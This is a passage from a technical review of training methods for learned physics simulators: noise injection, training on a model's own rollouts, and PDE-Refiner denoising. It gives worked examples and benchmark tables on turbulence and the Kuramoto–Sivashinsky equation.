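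They also compared four noise patterns, each with the same variance on the latest velocity: noise on that velocity only, the same noise on all five velocities, independent noise on each, and the random walk. The random walk gave the best rollouts.

Stachenfeld, Fielding and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Coarse Models for Efficient Turbulence Simulation*, tested noise on grid-based models of chaotic and turbulent systems. They normalised the inputs to unit variance, so a scale of 0.01 means noise at 1% of a variable's normal variation. After a scan for each system, they used these scales:

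| System | Noise scale |
|---|---|
| KS equation | 0.01 |
| Decaying 2D turbulence | 0.0001 |
| Decaying 3D compressible turbulence | 0.01 |
| 3D mixing layer with cooling | 0.001 |

The scales differ by a factor of 100, so a value that works for one flow may be far off for another.

Adding noise of 0.01 again made one-step predictions worse and rollouts more stable. The benefit was clearest for the 3D compressible flow. Without noise, when rollouts ran past the training period, the study's main network produced infinite values and a second network reached an error of 2.99 in normalised units. Noise made both more stable. Noise was particularly important for models that take many small steps. In the 2D flow, the FNO benefited the most.

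On the KS equation, noise made the predictions worse, plausibly because the penalty conflicts with chaos. If a rollout would have stayed stable without noise, adding it brings little stability and still reduces accuracy.

Noise had mixed effects on conserved quantities. It kept the mean velocity of the KS model near zero, along with the divergence of the 2D flow, which measures whether fluid appears or disappears. In the 3D flow, total mass, energy and the three components of momentum still drifted. Stachenfeld and colleagues suspect this is because these five totals are too small a part of a state with 163,840 numbers.

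The statistics of the noise support the same conclusion. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 at each point has a standard deviation of 0.00125 when averaged over the 64 points of the KS grid. Averaging over the 32,768 cells of the 3D grid nearly cancels it, leaving about 0.00006. The 3D model therefore almost never trained on a state with the wrong total mass, and had little chance to learn to correct one.

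Adding noise does not stabilize every architecture. Pfaff and colleagues used the same noise strategy to train MeshGraphNets and a simpler type of graph network on the flow around a wing, and only MeshGraphNets could produce stable rollouts. On another of their datasets, a MeshGraphNets model trained on trajectories of 400 steps ran for 40,000 steps.

### Does the noise resemble real errors?

The main objection to noise injection is that a model's own errors do not resemble independent Gaussian noise. In their paper on *TRACE*, a graph simulator for granular materials, Zhou, Yousefpour and colleagues (2026) argue that noise only partly closes the gap between training and use, because real errors are correlated in space and time.

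The noise added in training can differ greatly from the errors a rollout makes. On a 64 by 64 grid, independent noise spreads its energy evenly over all 4,096 waves that the grid can represent, so the 81 long waves with wavenumbers up to 4 in each direction receive about 2% of it. If a rollout puts the large eddies slightly in the wrong place, nearly all of the error is in those 81 waves. The noise also has zero mean, whereas a slow bias pushes the state in the same direction at every step.

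Random-walk noise makes the errors in a particle's recent history depend on one another, and the GNS comparison suggests that this helps. But each particle still receives its own noise, so the errors remain independent between particles.

Researchers have also matched the size of the noise to measured errors. For a model of a reacting flow, *Conditionally Parameterized, Discretization-Aware Neural Networks for Mesh-Based Modeling of Physical Systems* (2021) used noise with a standard deviation of 0.0013 on normalised inputs, based on the one-step error at a moment outside the training period. This makes the size of the noise realistic but leaves its shape unchanged.

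*MeshMask* (2025) modelled blood flow through aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries. The model's error varied over time with the inflow and also differed between directions. A suitable noise scale was hard to find for this 3D case, so the paper tested noise that followed the measured error over time. The results were similar to those with constant noise, and the paper kept a constant scale of 10 for two velocity components and 0.5 for the third. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that matching the noise more closely to the size of the errors may not help much if its spatial pattern is still wrong.

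A more direct answer is to combine noise with training on the model's own rollouts, which contain real errors. Zhou and colleagues first train on single steps with a little Gaussian noise on positions and velocities, then fine-tune on rollouts. Ramos, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sparse Observables in Parameterized Unsteady Flows Using Coarse-Mesh Graph Neural Networks*, use both at once. They unroll the model for a number of steps that increases during training, and add fresh noise at every step:

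noise = β × 0.25 × (standard deviation of the variable) × η

Here η is standard Gaussian noise, independent at each mesh point, and β is a random number between 0 and 1 that all points share. When β is near 0, the errors in the model's input are almost entirely its own, and as β approaches 1, the added noise reaches a quarter of the variable's normal variation. The combination significantly improved long rollouts.

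This is far more noise than in the turbulence study. In the one-number example with a = 1, noise of this average strength would shrink the signal to less than a thousandth of its size over 400 steps, the length of the study's 2D tests. Two things probably prevent such fading in the tests. The flow around the cylinder repeats in a cycle, so the values at many mesh points together identify the phase of the cycle despite the noise. Unrolled training also penalises fading directly, because the loss covers several steps.

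Many current models still use the original method. Garnier, Jeken-Rico and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Deep Learning for Intracranial Aneurysm Blood Flow Simulation and Risk Assessment*, added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the velocity and some other inputs of a network with 51 million parameters. *M4GN* (2025), a graph network that divides the mesh into segments, uses noise levels of 0.02 for flow around a cylinder and 0.003 for the deforming plate, as MeshGraphNets did five years earlier. *MeshMask* uses the same two values.

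The best noise scale may depend on the network as well as the dataset, so an old value, though convenient to reuse, may not suit a new network. On a third dataset, a deforming beam, *M4GN* and one of the models it was compared with used noise of 0.0001, while the others used 0.001.

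## What is gained by training on the model's own rollouts?

Training a model on its own rollouts exposes it to the errors it actually makes, while noise injection only imitates them. In most published tests, this keeps predictions accurate for longer and makes blow-up rarer. The gain varies a lot and is often small on chaotic systems.

List and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of attractors. A trained network has its own attractor, which never exactly matches the true one. One-step training samples states only from the true attractor, however large the dataset. In an unrolled run, the states move towards the network's attractor, where the network has to operate when it is used. Adding noise to true states doesn't guarantee this movement, since a perturbed state may be no closer to the network's attractor than the original.

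### The methods and their gradients

All the methods start from a true state, set û(0) = u(0) and apply the network K times. The usual loss compares every predicted state with the recorded one:

loss = ‖û(1) − u(1)‖² + … + ‖û(K) − u(K)‖²

Training on the model's own K-step rollouts is the same as one-step training when K = 1. For larger K, the methods differ mainly in their gradients.

The network uses the same weights θ at every step. Changing them alters û(3) directly, in the third application, and also indirectly, because û(1) and û(2) change as well. Full backpropagation counts all of these effects. The gradient of the error at step k is then a sum with one term for each application j from 1 to k:

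term j = ∂‖û(k) − u(k)‖²/∂û(k) × J(k−1) × … × J(j) × ∂F(û(j−1))/∂θ

Here J(i) is the Jacobian of the network at û(i), and the last factor is the effect of the weights on application j with its input held fixed. For j = k the product contains no Jacobians.

Unrolling without gradients between steps keeps only the term j = k. The rollout and the loss are the same as before, but the optimiser treats each predicted state as fixed data. This gives the same input-target pairs as Data as Demonstrator. Pushforward training also blocks these gradients, and uses only the error at the last step. Scheduled sampling instead changes the inputs. At each step the network receives the true state with a probability that falls during training, and its own prediction otherwise.

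| Method | Inputs after the first step | Loss covers | Gradient reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sampling | A mix of true and predicted states | Every step | Back to the last true input, if the chain is kept |
| Pushforward | Predicted states | The last step | The last application only |
| Unrolling without gradients | Predicted states | Every step | Each application separately |
| Full backpropagation | Predicted states | Every step | All earlier applications |

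Any of these methods can be combined with a curriculum that increases K during training. List and colleagues trained with K = 1, then 2, then 4 for Kolmogorov flow, and with K = 1, 4 and 16 for the flow around a cylinder. Another curriculum keeps K fixed and weights the loss at each step by exp(−c × the sum of the losses at earlier steps), where c is a constant, so later steps have little weight until the earlier ones are accurate.

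A model with a single weight shows why the gradient path matters. Suppose the true values on one trajectory are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and the model is x' = b·x. No single b fits both steps, because the first requires b = 0.9 and the second b = 0.56. One-step training gives b = 0.746 and a two-step rollout loss of 0.0269. Backpropagating through both steps gives b = 0.766 and the lowest possible rollout loss, 0.0255. Without gradients between the steps, training gives b = 0.795 and a loss of 0.0285, which is worse than one-step training. The procedure computes the right loss, but its gradient omits one effect of b, which is that a larger b also raises the input to the second step. Pushforward training on the last value alone would give b = 0.707, making the second value exact and the first wrong by 0.19.

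### The original pushforward experiment

Brandstetter and colleagues introduced pushforward training for a graph network with about a million parameters. The basic version uses three consecutive true states. The network predicts the second from the first, then predicts the third from its own prediction of the second. Only the second application contributes to the gradient. They add the loss on the third state to the ordinary one-step loss, so the network also trains on true states.

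Let e be the error of the first prediction, u the true second state and y the true third state. For small e, the loss on the second prediction is approximately

‖F(u) − y + Je‖²

Unlike noise injection, which penalises the network's response to errors in all directions, this loss penalises only its response to the errors it makes. The cross term between F(u) − y and Je averages to zero with random noise, but not here. If the network makes the same mistake at every step, it can learn to compensate for it at the next step.

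Brandstetter and colleagues found that cutting the gradient through the first application made training faster and seemingly more stable, but they write that they aren't sure why. They guess that the error e has to stay large enough to be useful. If the gradient were kept, the optimiser could lower the loss by shrinking e, and the network would get less practice at handling imperfect inputs. But a smaller first error is also desirable, so this can't be the whole explanation.

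One test of pushforward training used the Burgers equation without diffusion, a one-dimensional problem whose solutions form shocks. Rollouts lasted 1,000 steps, or 16 seconds of simulated time, and failed if their average absolute error exceeded 10% of the largest true value. Far more rollouts survived with pushforward training than without it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 did worse than no remedy, because it made the rollouts more stable but less accurate, and the failure threshold measures accuracy.

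This is limited evidence against noise because the comparison covers only one noise level, and the levels that Stachenfeld and colleagues chose for their turbulence models differed by a factor of 100 between systems. The noisy model might also have done better than its rival if the comparison had measured the stable horizon.

The paper's other contribution was temporal bundling, in which each call of the network predicts several time steps. From the state û(n), the network outputs M rates of change d(1), …, d(M), and the next M states are

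û(n + m) = û(n) + m·Δt·d(m),  for m = 1, …, M

A rollout of 250 steps with M = 25 needs only 10 calls, so the network receives its own output as input 9 times instead of 249. But each call has to predict further ahead, which is harder. Bundling also can't remove the error growth caused by chaos, because the true dynamics amplify an error by the same factor over 25 steps whether the network covers them in one call or in 25.

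An FNO with both techniques accumulated less error than an FNO with ordinary unrolled training. On the shock problem with 100 grid points, the error fell from 11.93 to 0.54. On a test set that mixed several equations, it fell from 10.16 to 5.69. Since the two FNOs differed in both techniques, these figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Separating better inputs from better gradients

In unrolled training, the network trains on states it has predicted itself and, with full backpropagation, also receives information about the later consequences of each step. List and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing one-step training, unrolling without gradients between steps, and unrolling with full backpropagation, using the same data and random seeds.

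Their main experiments use correction models, in which a cheap numerical solver S advances the state and a network f then corrects the result:

û(n+1) = f(S(û(n)))

Over 400 such models were trained on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) equation, the flow around a cylinder and Kolmogorov flow. The solver has to be inaccurate enough to leave errors for the network to correct. For the KS equation, the solver alone diverged within 14 steps on average.

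Unrolling without gradients lowered the rollout error by 33% on average compared with one-step training. Full backpropagation lowered it further, but the paper reports the amount in two ways. It gives an average improvement of 92% over one-step training, and elsewhere it attributes 33% to the better inputs and "another improvement of 15%" to the gradients. The two agree if full backpropagation cut the error by about 48%, because the one-step error is then 92% larger than the error with full backpropagation. On this reading, about two thirds of the reduction comes from the inputs and one third from the gradients.

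The gain doesn't seem to come from training on more data. An unrolled example contains K target states instead of one, but for the KS equation, enlarging the batches in one-step training by a factor of K made no difference.

Unrolling also improved stability. On the KS equation, models trained on one step were the most likely to blow up, and those trained with full backpropagation were the most stable. The largest networks stayed stable for nearly 1,000 steps, the limit of the test.

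With large networks, unrolling without gradients lost its advantage and in some cases did worse than one-step training. List and colleagues suggest that the attractor of a large, accurate network is already close to the true one, so unrolling adds few new states to training while the error in the gradient remains.

Network size still had the biggest effect on accuracy. For correction models, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters. Achieving a 33% cut in error by enlarging the network would therefore take about 3.3 times as many parameters, and a 48% cut about seven times as many. These figures are rough because the scaling estimate uses a different error measure. Unrolling doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished model, whereas enlarging the network usually does.

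### Why an intermediate K works best

In practice, the gradient becomes unusable as the training rollout gets longer, even though a longer rollout exposes the network to more of its own states.

With full backpropagation, the problem is exploding gradients. The gradient contains the same product of Jacobians that determines how much a small error at step j has grown by step k. In a chaotic system, this product grows on average like e^(λt). For the KS equation in this study, λ = 0.0804 per step, so the factor is 1.6 after 6 steps, 4.3 after 18 and about 3,100 after 100. In a 100-step rollout, the effects of the first few steps would therefore dominate the gradient. Even a correct gradient can be useless here, because it holds only for tiny changes in the weights, and a change of normal size puts the late part of the rollout on a completely different trajectory.

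An untrained or badly trained network can also amplify errors faster than the true system does. If errors grow by 5% per step, they are 131 times larger after 100 steps, even if the true system isn't chaotic. The true system's Lyapunov time is therefore a poor guide to a safe K early in training.

Cutting the gradient between steps avoids the explosion but leaves out a larger share of the true gradient as the rollout gets longer. Full backpropagation over K steps adds up K(K + 1)/2 terms, and the cut version keeps K of them. That is 2 of 3 terms at K = 2, 6 of 21 at K = 6, and 18 of 171 at K = 18. In a chaotic system the missing terms also tend to be the largest, because they contain the longest products of Jacobians. The single-weight example above shows what can go wrong when just one term is missing.

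List and colleagues tested different values of K on the KS equation, starting every run from the same network, already trained on single steps. Without gradients between steps, rollout error fell as K increased to 6, then rose steeply. With full backpropagation, the error kept falling at larger K, and training diverged only above K = 18. These two limits are about 0.5 and 1.5 Lyapunov times.

Changing the time step should also affect the limits differently. The gradient explosion depends on how much physical time the rollout covers, so halving the time step should let full backpropagation work over about twice as many steps. The error in the cut gradient also depends on the number of steps, so a smaller time step would probably shorten the physical time over which that gradient is usable.

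A curriculum that raises K gradually avoids the worst of both problems, because the network no longer produces wild states by the time K is large. Models that started with a large K were less accurate than models trained this way. The learning rate also had to fall during training, especially for large networks.

Other ways of shortening the gradient helped little. When training started at K = 6 without a curriculum, leaving the first step out of both the loss and the gradient, much as pushforward training does, helped slightly. Splitting the chain into two or three shorter pieces did not help. The best results came from one-step training followed by full backpropagation. Cutting the gradient seems to help most while the network is still poor, and a curriculum is another way to handle that phase. This may explain why Brandstetter and colleagues found it better to cut the gradient.

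### Correcting a solver and replacing it

The 33% and 48% apply to networks that correct a solver. Most learned simulators replace the solver, so List and colleagues repeated their tests with such networks on the KS equation and the cylinder flow. The errors were roughly ten times as large as those of the corresponding correction models. Unrolling without gradients improved on one-step training by 41%, and full backpropagation improved on this by a further 30%. Unrolling without gradients did best for small networks, and full backpropagation did better only for larger ones. On a more realistic problem, the air flow around a wing near the speed of sound, unrolling lowered the error of a U-Net by up to 41%.

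In another experiment, the solver covered an adjustable fraction of each time step and the network had to make up the rest. Unrolling helped at every fraction from 10% to 90%. When the solver covered nearly all of the step, the version without gradients did best, probably because the omitted gradient terms mattered least there.

Keeping a solver in the loop improved accuracy much more than any choice of gradient did. A correction model trained without gradients between steps was on average 13.3 times as accurate as a pure network of the same size trained with full backpropagation. The factor was between about 14 and 30 for the KS equation, and 4.9 on average for Kolmogorov flow. The gain depends heavily on the solver. A correction model also has to run that solver at every step, which reduces the speed advantage that motivates learned simulators.

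The result is useful in practice because most scientific codes can't supply derivatives. Full backpropagation through a correction model requires a differentiable solver, which often means rewriting the code. Unrolling without gradients requires only a way to pass states between the solver and the network.

However, this works only if the network outputs the new state. In many turbulence models, the network instead supplies a force or stress that the solver uses during its step. The prediction can then be compared with the recorded state only after the solver has run, so the gradient has to pass through the solver to reach the network. The alternative is to compute target values for the force or stress from high-resolution data. These targets depend on how the researcher filters the data, and a network that matches them well can still perform badly inside the solver.

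### Newer comparisons

Sankaran and colleagues compared the methods directly while developing WaveLiT, a family of small networks that includes WaveLiT-9.5M. They took a network trained on one-step prediction and fine-tuned it on a turbulent radiative layer, where hot and cold gas mix and the mixture loses heat by radiation. In their version of scheduled sampling, the share of true inputs falls from 100% to 10% and gradients pass back through K = 8 steps, so it is a variant of full backpropagation with different inputs. The table gives the median VRMSE.

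| Method | One step | Steps 2–8 | Steps 9–26 | Steps 27–56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.147 | 0.380 | 0.787 | 1.024 |
| Scheduled sampling, K = 8 | 0.151 | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.874 |
| Full backpropagation, K = 4 | 0.149 | 0.319 | 0.711 | 0.931 |
| Full backpropagation, K = 8 | 0.160 | 0.319 | 0.646 | 0.897 |
| Pushforward, K = 4 | 0.163 | 0.351 | 0.678 | 0.900 |
| Pushforward, K = 8 | 0.185 | 0.371 | 0.678 | 0.966 |

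Every method improved the rollout, but the late part remained poor with all of them. A forecast with no skill, which predicts the field's mean everywhere, would score 1, and 0.874 is still close to that.

Sankaran and colleagues chose scheduled sampling for their other experiments because it combined a low rollout error with little loss of one-step accuracy. Its lead over full backpropagation is probably too small to matter. They also tested the curriculum that weights later steps by the earlier losses. When the constant c is zero, this method is the same as ordinary backpropagation, yet it scored 0.877 in the last window. If that run also used K = 8, two runs of the same method differed by 0.02, almost as much as the gap between scheduled sampling and full backpropagation.

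Pushforward training reduced one-step accuracy the most, and the reduction grew with K. The original method used two steps and kept a one-step term in the loss. The version here appears to have had no such term, so nothing in the loss rewarded accurate predictions from true states. At K = 8, the network also had to return to the recorded trajectory in one step from a state with seven steps of accumulated drift. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the original two-step version.

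The bound from earlier in the report, ε(L^n − 1)/(L − 1), helps explain why a model can get worse at one step and better at fifty. Sankaran and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on rollouts raises the one-step error ε but lowers the amplification L. Suppose it raises ε from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers L from 1.05 to 1.03. The bound is then higher for the first 54 steps and lower after that, and at 100 steps it is 1.2 instead of 2.6. Chaos limits how far fine-tuning can lower L.

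Their results on other systems partly fit this explanation. The table shows the VRMSE of WaveLiT-9.5M over steps 21 to 60, before and after fine-tuning with scheduled sampling.

| System | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound waves in a maze | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| Shear flow | 0.381 | 0.254 |
| Turbulent radiative layer | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| Active matter | 1.302 | 1.320 |
| Rayleigh-Bénard convection | 1.169 | 1.480 |

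Sound waves don't amplify errors much, and fine-tuning cut the error there by a third. On convection, it made the rollout worse. The table shows the convection network after 40,000 training steps, because it had diverged further by the planned end at 50,000. Chaos alone can't explain this failure, since fine-tuning improved a smaller WaveLiT network's convection rollouts, from 2.71 to 1.91. But fine-tuning can also greatly reduce one-step accuracy. On the shear flow, it raised the smaller network's one-step error from 0.0024 to 0.031, while lowering its late-rollout error only from 1.07 to 0.83.

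In *HERO*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from pushforward training with K = 5 and added a loss that compares the current rollout with the network's own failures. From each starting state, they generated up to three additional rollouts: one from an older copy of the network, one from a slightly perturbed input and one that copies the current rollout. They ranked these by total error, spectral error, energy error and error growth, and used the worst as the reference. The added loss is large when the current rollout doesn't beat the reference by a set margin.

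They tested the method on nine equations, with 50 short training trajectories for each. The next table gives the average accurate horizon of an FNO, here the number of steps for which its error stayed within 10% of the size of the true field. The test stops counting at 100 steps.

| Test | One-step | Pushforward | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation | 35.6 | 68.0 | 81.7 |
| KS equation | 43.8 | 44.7 | 53.3 |
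| Anisotropic diffusion | 8.2 | 12.9 | 26.6 |
| Decaying turbulence | 17.6 | 22.3 | 26.5 |

Pushforward training almost doubled the accurate horizon on the Burgers equation but added only one step on the chaotic KS equation. HERO did better on both, but its rollouts of decaying turbulence were far from realistic after 100 steps. Their average error was 4.1 times the size of the true field, compared with 6.3 for pushforward training and 13.6 for one-step training. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1, so an error of 4.1 means the predicted flow was on average at least three times as strong as the true flow.

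It isn't clear why HERO works as well as it does. The reference rollout supplies no gradient of its own, so the additional loss only changes how much weight each training example receives. With the settings in the paper, the multiplier for an example is

1 + 0.02 × s

where s lies between 0 and 1. The weights therefore differ by at most 2%. Yet when Zhang and colleagues switched this loss off for the turbulence test and left everything else in place, the average rollout error rose from 1.06 to 1.66. A 2% change in the weighting seems too small to have such an effect by itself.

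In these tests, pushforward training also tended to reduce the one-step error, for example from 0.043 to 0.018 on the Burgers equation, whereas WaveLiT's one-step error rose. This may be because the FNOs were trained from scratch on very little data, where a network's own imperfect states serve as additional examples. WaveLiT was already accurate on true states, so training on its own states could more easily make it less accurate there.

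### Why long rollouts favour blurred predictions

In a chaotic system, training on very long rollouts (very large K) would be a problem even with a perfect gradient, because the recorded trajectory stops being a sensible target.

In a chaotic system, two true starting states that differ by less than the network can resolve lead, after enough steps, to unrelated recorded states. The network's rollouts from the two starts stay almost the same, so it makes nearly the same prediction for two different targets. As with coarse inputs, predicting the average of the targets then minimises the squared error. Over many such starting states, that average is a smooth field close to the long-run mean.

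How much the network gains by blurring depends on the correlation ρ between its prediction and the truth. Suppose both fields have zero mean, and the prediction has s times the true amplitude. Then

VRMSE² = 1 + s² − 2sρ

If a prediction has amplitude s relative to the true flow and correlation ρ with it, its relative root-mean-square error is √(1 + s² − 2sρ), which is lowest at s = ρ. If the correlation has dropped to 0.5, a prediction with realistic amplitude has an error of 1.0, while the same pattern at half the amplitude has an error of 0.87. The weaker prediction contains no more information about the true flow, and its energy is only a quarter of the true value.

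These two scores are very close to the 1.024 and 0.874 in the WaveLiT comparison. Fine-tuning could have produced the improvement through better dynamics or merely by weakening the predicted flow. VRMSE can't distinguish between these explanations, but a comparison of energy spectra could.

The formula also applies to each wave separately. In a turbulent flow, the small eddies usually lose their correlation with the truth first, so a network minimizes its loss by weakening them first. The large eddies keep most of their strength for longer, so a map of the flow looks blurred. A network that removes 1.7% of an eddy's strength per step halves it in 40 steps, but the change would hardly show in a one-step test.

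How soon this matters depends on the model's accuracy. With the Lyapunov exponent given above for the KS equation, a relative error of 0.001 takes about 86 steps to grow as large as the field itself, so the limits of 6 and 18 steps that List and colleagues found probably came from the gradients rather than from blurring. In the radiative layer, the baseline's VRMSE averaged 0.38 over steps 2 to 8. If the baseline's predictions had the right amplitude, their correlation with the truth was about 0.93, and even an eight-step loss would favour reducing their amplitude by 7%. Developers who fine-tune weather models on rollouts of several days face the same problem.

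Training on the model's own rollouts can lead it to predict the average state, even when no gradients pass back through the rollout. The optimiser still fits a single step from each drifted state to the recorded state. Once the drifted and recorded states are unrelated, the best such step leads to the average state.

Long targets cause less trouble in systems that settle down. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned TRACE, their simulator of granular materials, by running it on its own predictions up to some starting step and then computing the loss over a later segment. In their test, a column of grains collapses into a pile and friction brings the grains to rest. The shape of the pile probably depends little on small errors during the fall, so the recorded result remains a useful target to the end. TRACE's final deposits were 58% to 89% more accurate than those of two earlier graph simulators. TRACE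 also stores a memory of each contact between grains and enforces a friction law, so the fine-tuning accounts for at most part of this gain.

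## How do denoising refiners recover what one-step training neglects?

A denoising refiner changes how much each part of the next state counts in the loss, whereas noise injection and unrolled training change the states a network trains on. The refiner predicts the next state, then improves that prediction in a few denoising passes, each aimed at lower-amplitude detail than the one before. Lippe and colleagues introduced the approach with PDE-Refiner, after comparing several training methods on the KS equation and finding that all of them neglected low-amplitude waves.

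### What squared error leaves out

The mean squared error of a field is the sum of the squared errors of its waves, so the strong waves dominate it. Omitting a wave of amplitude a from a prediction adds a²/2. On the KS equation, the one-step U-Net had a mean squared error of 27 × 10⁻⁹. Omitting a wave of amplitude 0.0001 would add 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than the spread between training runs of the same network. One-step training therefore barely penalises errors in such a wave.

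The strong waves of the KS equation have wavenumbers from 1 to about 25. The one-step network's errors were about the same size at every wavenumber, so they were small relative to the strong waves and large relative to the weak ones.

Weak waves become important later because the term u u_x multiplies waves together. The product of waves with wavenumbers 30 and 20 contains waves with wavenumbers 50 and 10, so an error at wavenumber 30 soon causes one at wavenumber 10. The effect is negligible in one step, but over a long rollout it reaches the large waves that determine whether the forecast is right.

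To test this diagnosis, Lippe and colleagues trained both kinds of model on coarser copies of the data. The one-step network stayed accurate for about as long with 32 grid points as with 256. PDE-Refiner did no better than the one-step network at 32 points, but its advantage grew with the resolution. A grid of 32 points can only represent wavenumbers up to 16, so the one-step network gained almost nothing from finer waves, even when its data included them. The test shows that PDE-Refiner needs this fine detail to outperform the one-step network, but it doesn't trace how errors spread from small waves to large ones.

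Simpler corrections did not extend the accurate horizon. A loss that gave high frequencies more weight made the network less accurate on the strong waves, which shortened the horizon from 75.4 to 66.9 seconds, or to 8.7 seconds with a steeper weighting. Deleting every wave above wavenumber 60 and resetting the mean to zero after each step left the horizon at 74.8 seconds. The network therefore has to predict a wide band of weak waves correctly, since excess energy at the very highest frequencies was not the main problem.

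### How the refinement works

PDE-Refiner uses one network with three inputs: the previous state, a current guess at the next state, and the number k of the pass. In pass 0 the guess is zero everywhere, and the network predicts the next state as in one-step training. Each later pass, from k = 1 to K, adds random noise ε to the guess û. The network outputs an estimate ε̂ of that noise, and the procedure subtracts it:

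new guess = û + σ_k ε − σ_k ε̂,  with σ_k = σ_min^(k/K)

For the KS equation, σ_min² is 2 × 10⁻⁷. With K = 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.076 in the first pass, 0.0058 in the second and 0.00045 in the third.

Refinement improves the guess because the network was trained on true next states with noise added. In a rollout, the guess is the true state u plus some error e, so the network receives u + e + σ_k ε. It has learned to output the difference between its input and a true state, divided by σ_k, which is now ε + e/σ_k. Subtracting σ_k times this output removes the error along with the noise, whereas subtracting only the noise would leave the guess unchanged. This works only if e is not much larger than the noise, which is why the first passes use more noise than the last.

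The noise also hides any detail weaker than σ_k, so the network can't copy that detail from the guess and must predict it from the previous state. Because the target is noise of unit size, an error of δ in the state counts as δ/σ_k in the loss. In the last pass, this multiplies the squared error by five million, so the missing wave of amplitude 0.0001 adds 0.025 to the loss, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁹ in the ordinary loss.

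Gaussian noise has the same strength at every wavenumber, so which waves a refinement pass improves depends on their amplitude, not their wavelength. On the KS equation, refinement also improved the waves at wavenumbers 1 to 6, which are long but weak. The strongest wave, at wavenumber 7, stopped improving after the first pass.

Lippe and colleagues trained a second network to predict the first one's errors, but the accurate horizon barely changed, at 75.7 seconds. The strong waves dominate those errors too, and the second network overfitted. PDE-Refiner trains on true states with random noise added, so it sees a new example every time. With a tenth of the training trajectories, it stayed accurate for 75.3 seconds, as long as the one-step network did with all of them. On the smaller set, the one-step network stayed accurate for 52.8 seconds.

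PDE-Refiner starts from a direct prediction, while a standard diffusion model starts from pure noise. It also needs only a few passes and reduces the noise much further, because a simulator of a deterministic system has to produce one precise answer, whereas an image generator can leave a little noise behind. The two methods are otherwise so similar that Lippe and colleagues ran PDE-Refiner with ordinary diffusion software. In that version the network's target is √(1 − σ²)ε − σu. When σ = 1, the target is −u, so the network predicts the next state as usual but with its sign reversed. When σ is small, the target is almost entirely the noise ε.

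### Results on the KS equation

The table shows how long the rollouts kept a correlation above 0.8 with the truth. All methods use the same type of U-Net.

| Method | Accurate horizon (seconds) | One-step squared error (× 10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|
| One-step training | 75.4 | 27 |
| Two past states as input | 61.7 | 15 |
| Four times the parameters | 79.7 | 10 |
| Average of five networks | 79.7 | 5.6 |
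| Pushforward training | 75.4 | 28 |
| Diffusion, cosine schedule | 75.2 | 31 |
| Diffusion, PDE-Refiner's schedule | 88.9 | 2.9 |
| PDE-Refiner, 1 pass | 89.8 | 3.1 |
| PDE-Refiner, 3 passes | 97.5 | 5.8 |
| PDE-Refiner, 8 passes | 98.3 | 6.2 |

A single refinement pass extends the horizon by 19% over one-step training. Lippe and colleagues describe the gain as 20% over the best baseline, but the best baselines lasted 79.7 seconds, so the gain over them is 13%. With three passes, the gain is 29% over one-step training and 22% over the best baselines, and more passes add little.

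The noise schedule accounts for much of this improvement. The cosine schedule, a common choice for images, gave the diffusion model no advantage over one-step training, while PDE-Refiner's schedule extended the horizon by almost 14 seconds. The exact minimum noise variance, σ_min², matters less. Any value between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ gave a horizon of about 98 seconds, and 10⁻⁴ still gave 87.5 seconds.

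The average of five networks provides good evidence for the spectral diagnosis. Its one-step error was slightly lower than that of PDE-Refiner with three passes, yet its rollouts diverged from the true trajectory about 18 seconds earlier. The total size of the one-step error can't explain this difference, so the distribution of that error across spatial frequencies probably does.

The poor result with two past states has another cause. The change between the two inputs is almost the same as the change the network has to predict, so the network fits mainly the small difference between the two changes. Classical solvers that extrapolate from such higher-order differences are also prone to rapid error growth.

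PDE-Refiner also stayed stable for a long time on this equation, with an accurate spectrum for more than 500 steps, but the added noise eventually caused energy to build up at the highest frequencies. Deleting the waves above wavenumber 60 at each step kept the spectrum accurate to the end of the test at 1,000 steps. The one-step network still had too much high-frequency energy after the same correction.

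### Other flows, other networks and uncertainty

On Kolmogorov flow, PDE-Refiner extended the U-Net's accurate horizon from 9.66 to 10.66 time units, or 10%. Lippe and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the flow's spectrum. At a resolution of 64 by 64, the flow has energy at all wavenumbers, so training on squared error neglects less of the spectrum. A refiner also cannot exactly recover the eddies that the coarse grid leaves out.

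The gain also depends on the network. With three passes, an FNO's horizon on the KS equation rose from 73.6 to 85.4 seconds, or 16%. The horizon of a dilated ResNet, a convolutional network that works at full resolution throughout, rose from 80.3 to 98.8 seconds, or 23%. Lippe and colleagues suspect that the FNO predicts fine-grained noise poorly because its Fourier layers discard short waves. But doubling the number of waves those layers kept, from 32 to 64, didn't help, so this explanation is incomplete.

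Because the noise is random, repeated rollouts from the same starting state gradually separate. Lippe and colleagues generated 32 rollouts for each test trajectory and recorded when the correlation between them fell below 0.8. The time at which this happened predicted how long the rollouts would stay close to the truth, with an R² of 0.86. An ensemble of four separately trained networks did slightly better, at 0.89, and small random changes to the starting state gave 0.82. *DiffusionRollout* (2026) chooses the length of each step according to this kind of uncertainty, and reports lower errors on long rollouts than PDE-Refiner had with any of six fixed step lengths.

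### Independent tests

*Predicting Change, Not States* (2024) describes a separate implementation with three passes, which tended to improve rollouts across many equations and networks. The most detailed independent test, in Kohl, Chen and Thuerey's *Benchmarking Autoregressive Conditional Diffusion Models for Turbulent Flow Simulation* (2023), was less favourable. They followed the published pseudocode but used their own U-Net, and compared the results with those of the same U-Net under other training methods and of a full diffusion model. The table gives the mean squared error over whole rollouts of 60 to 100 steps.

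| Method | Wake behind a cylinder (× 10⁻⁵) | Flow near the speed of sound (× 10⁻³) | Turbulence (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training | 2.7 | 2.3 | 26 |
| PDE-Refiner | 3.5 | 7.1 | 121 |
| Noise injection | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Unrolled training | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Full diffusion model | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

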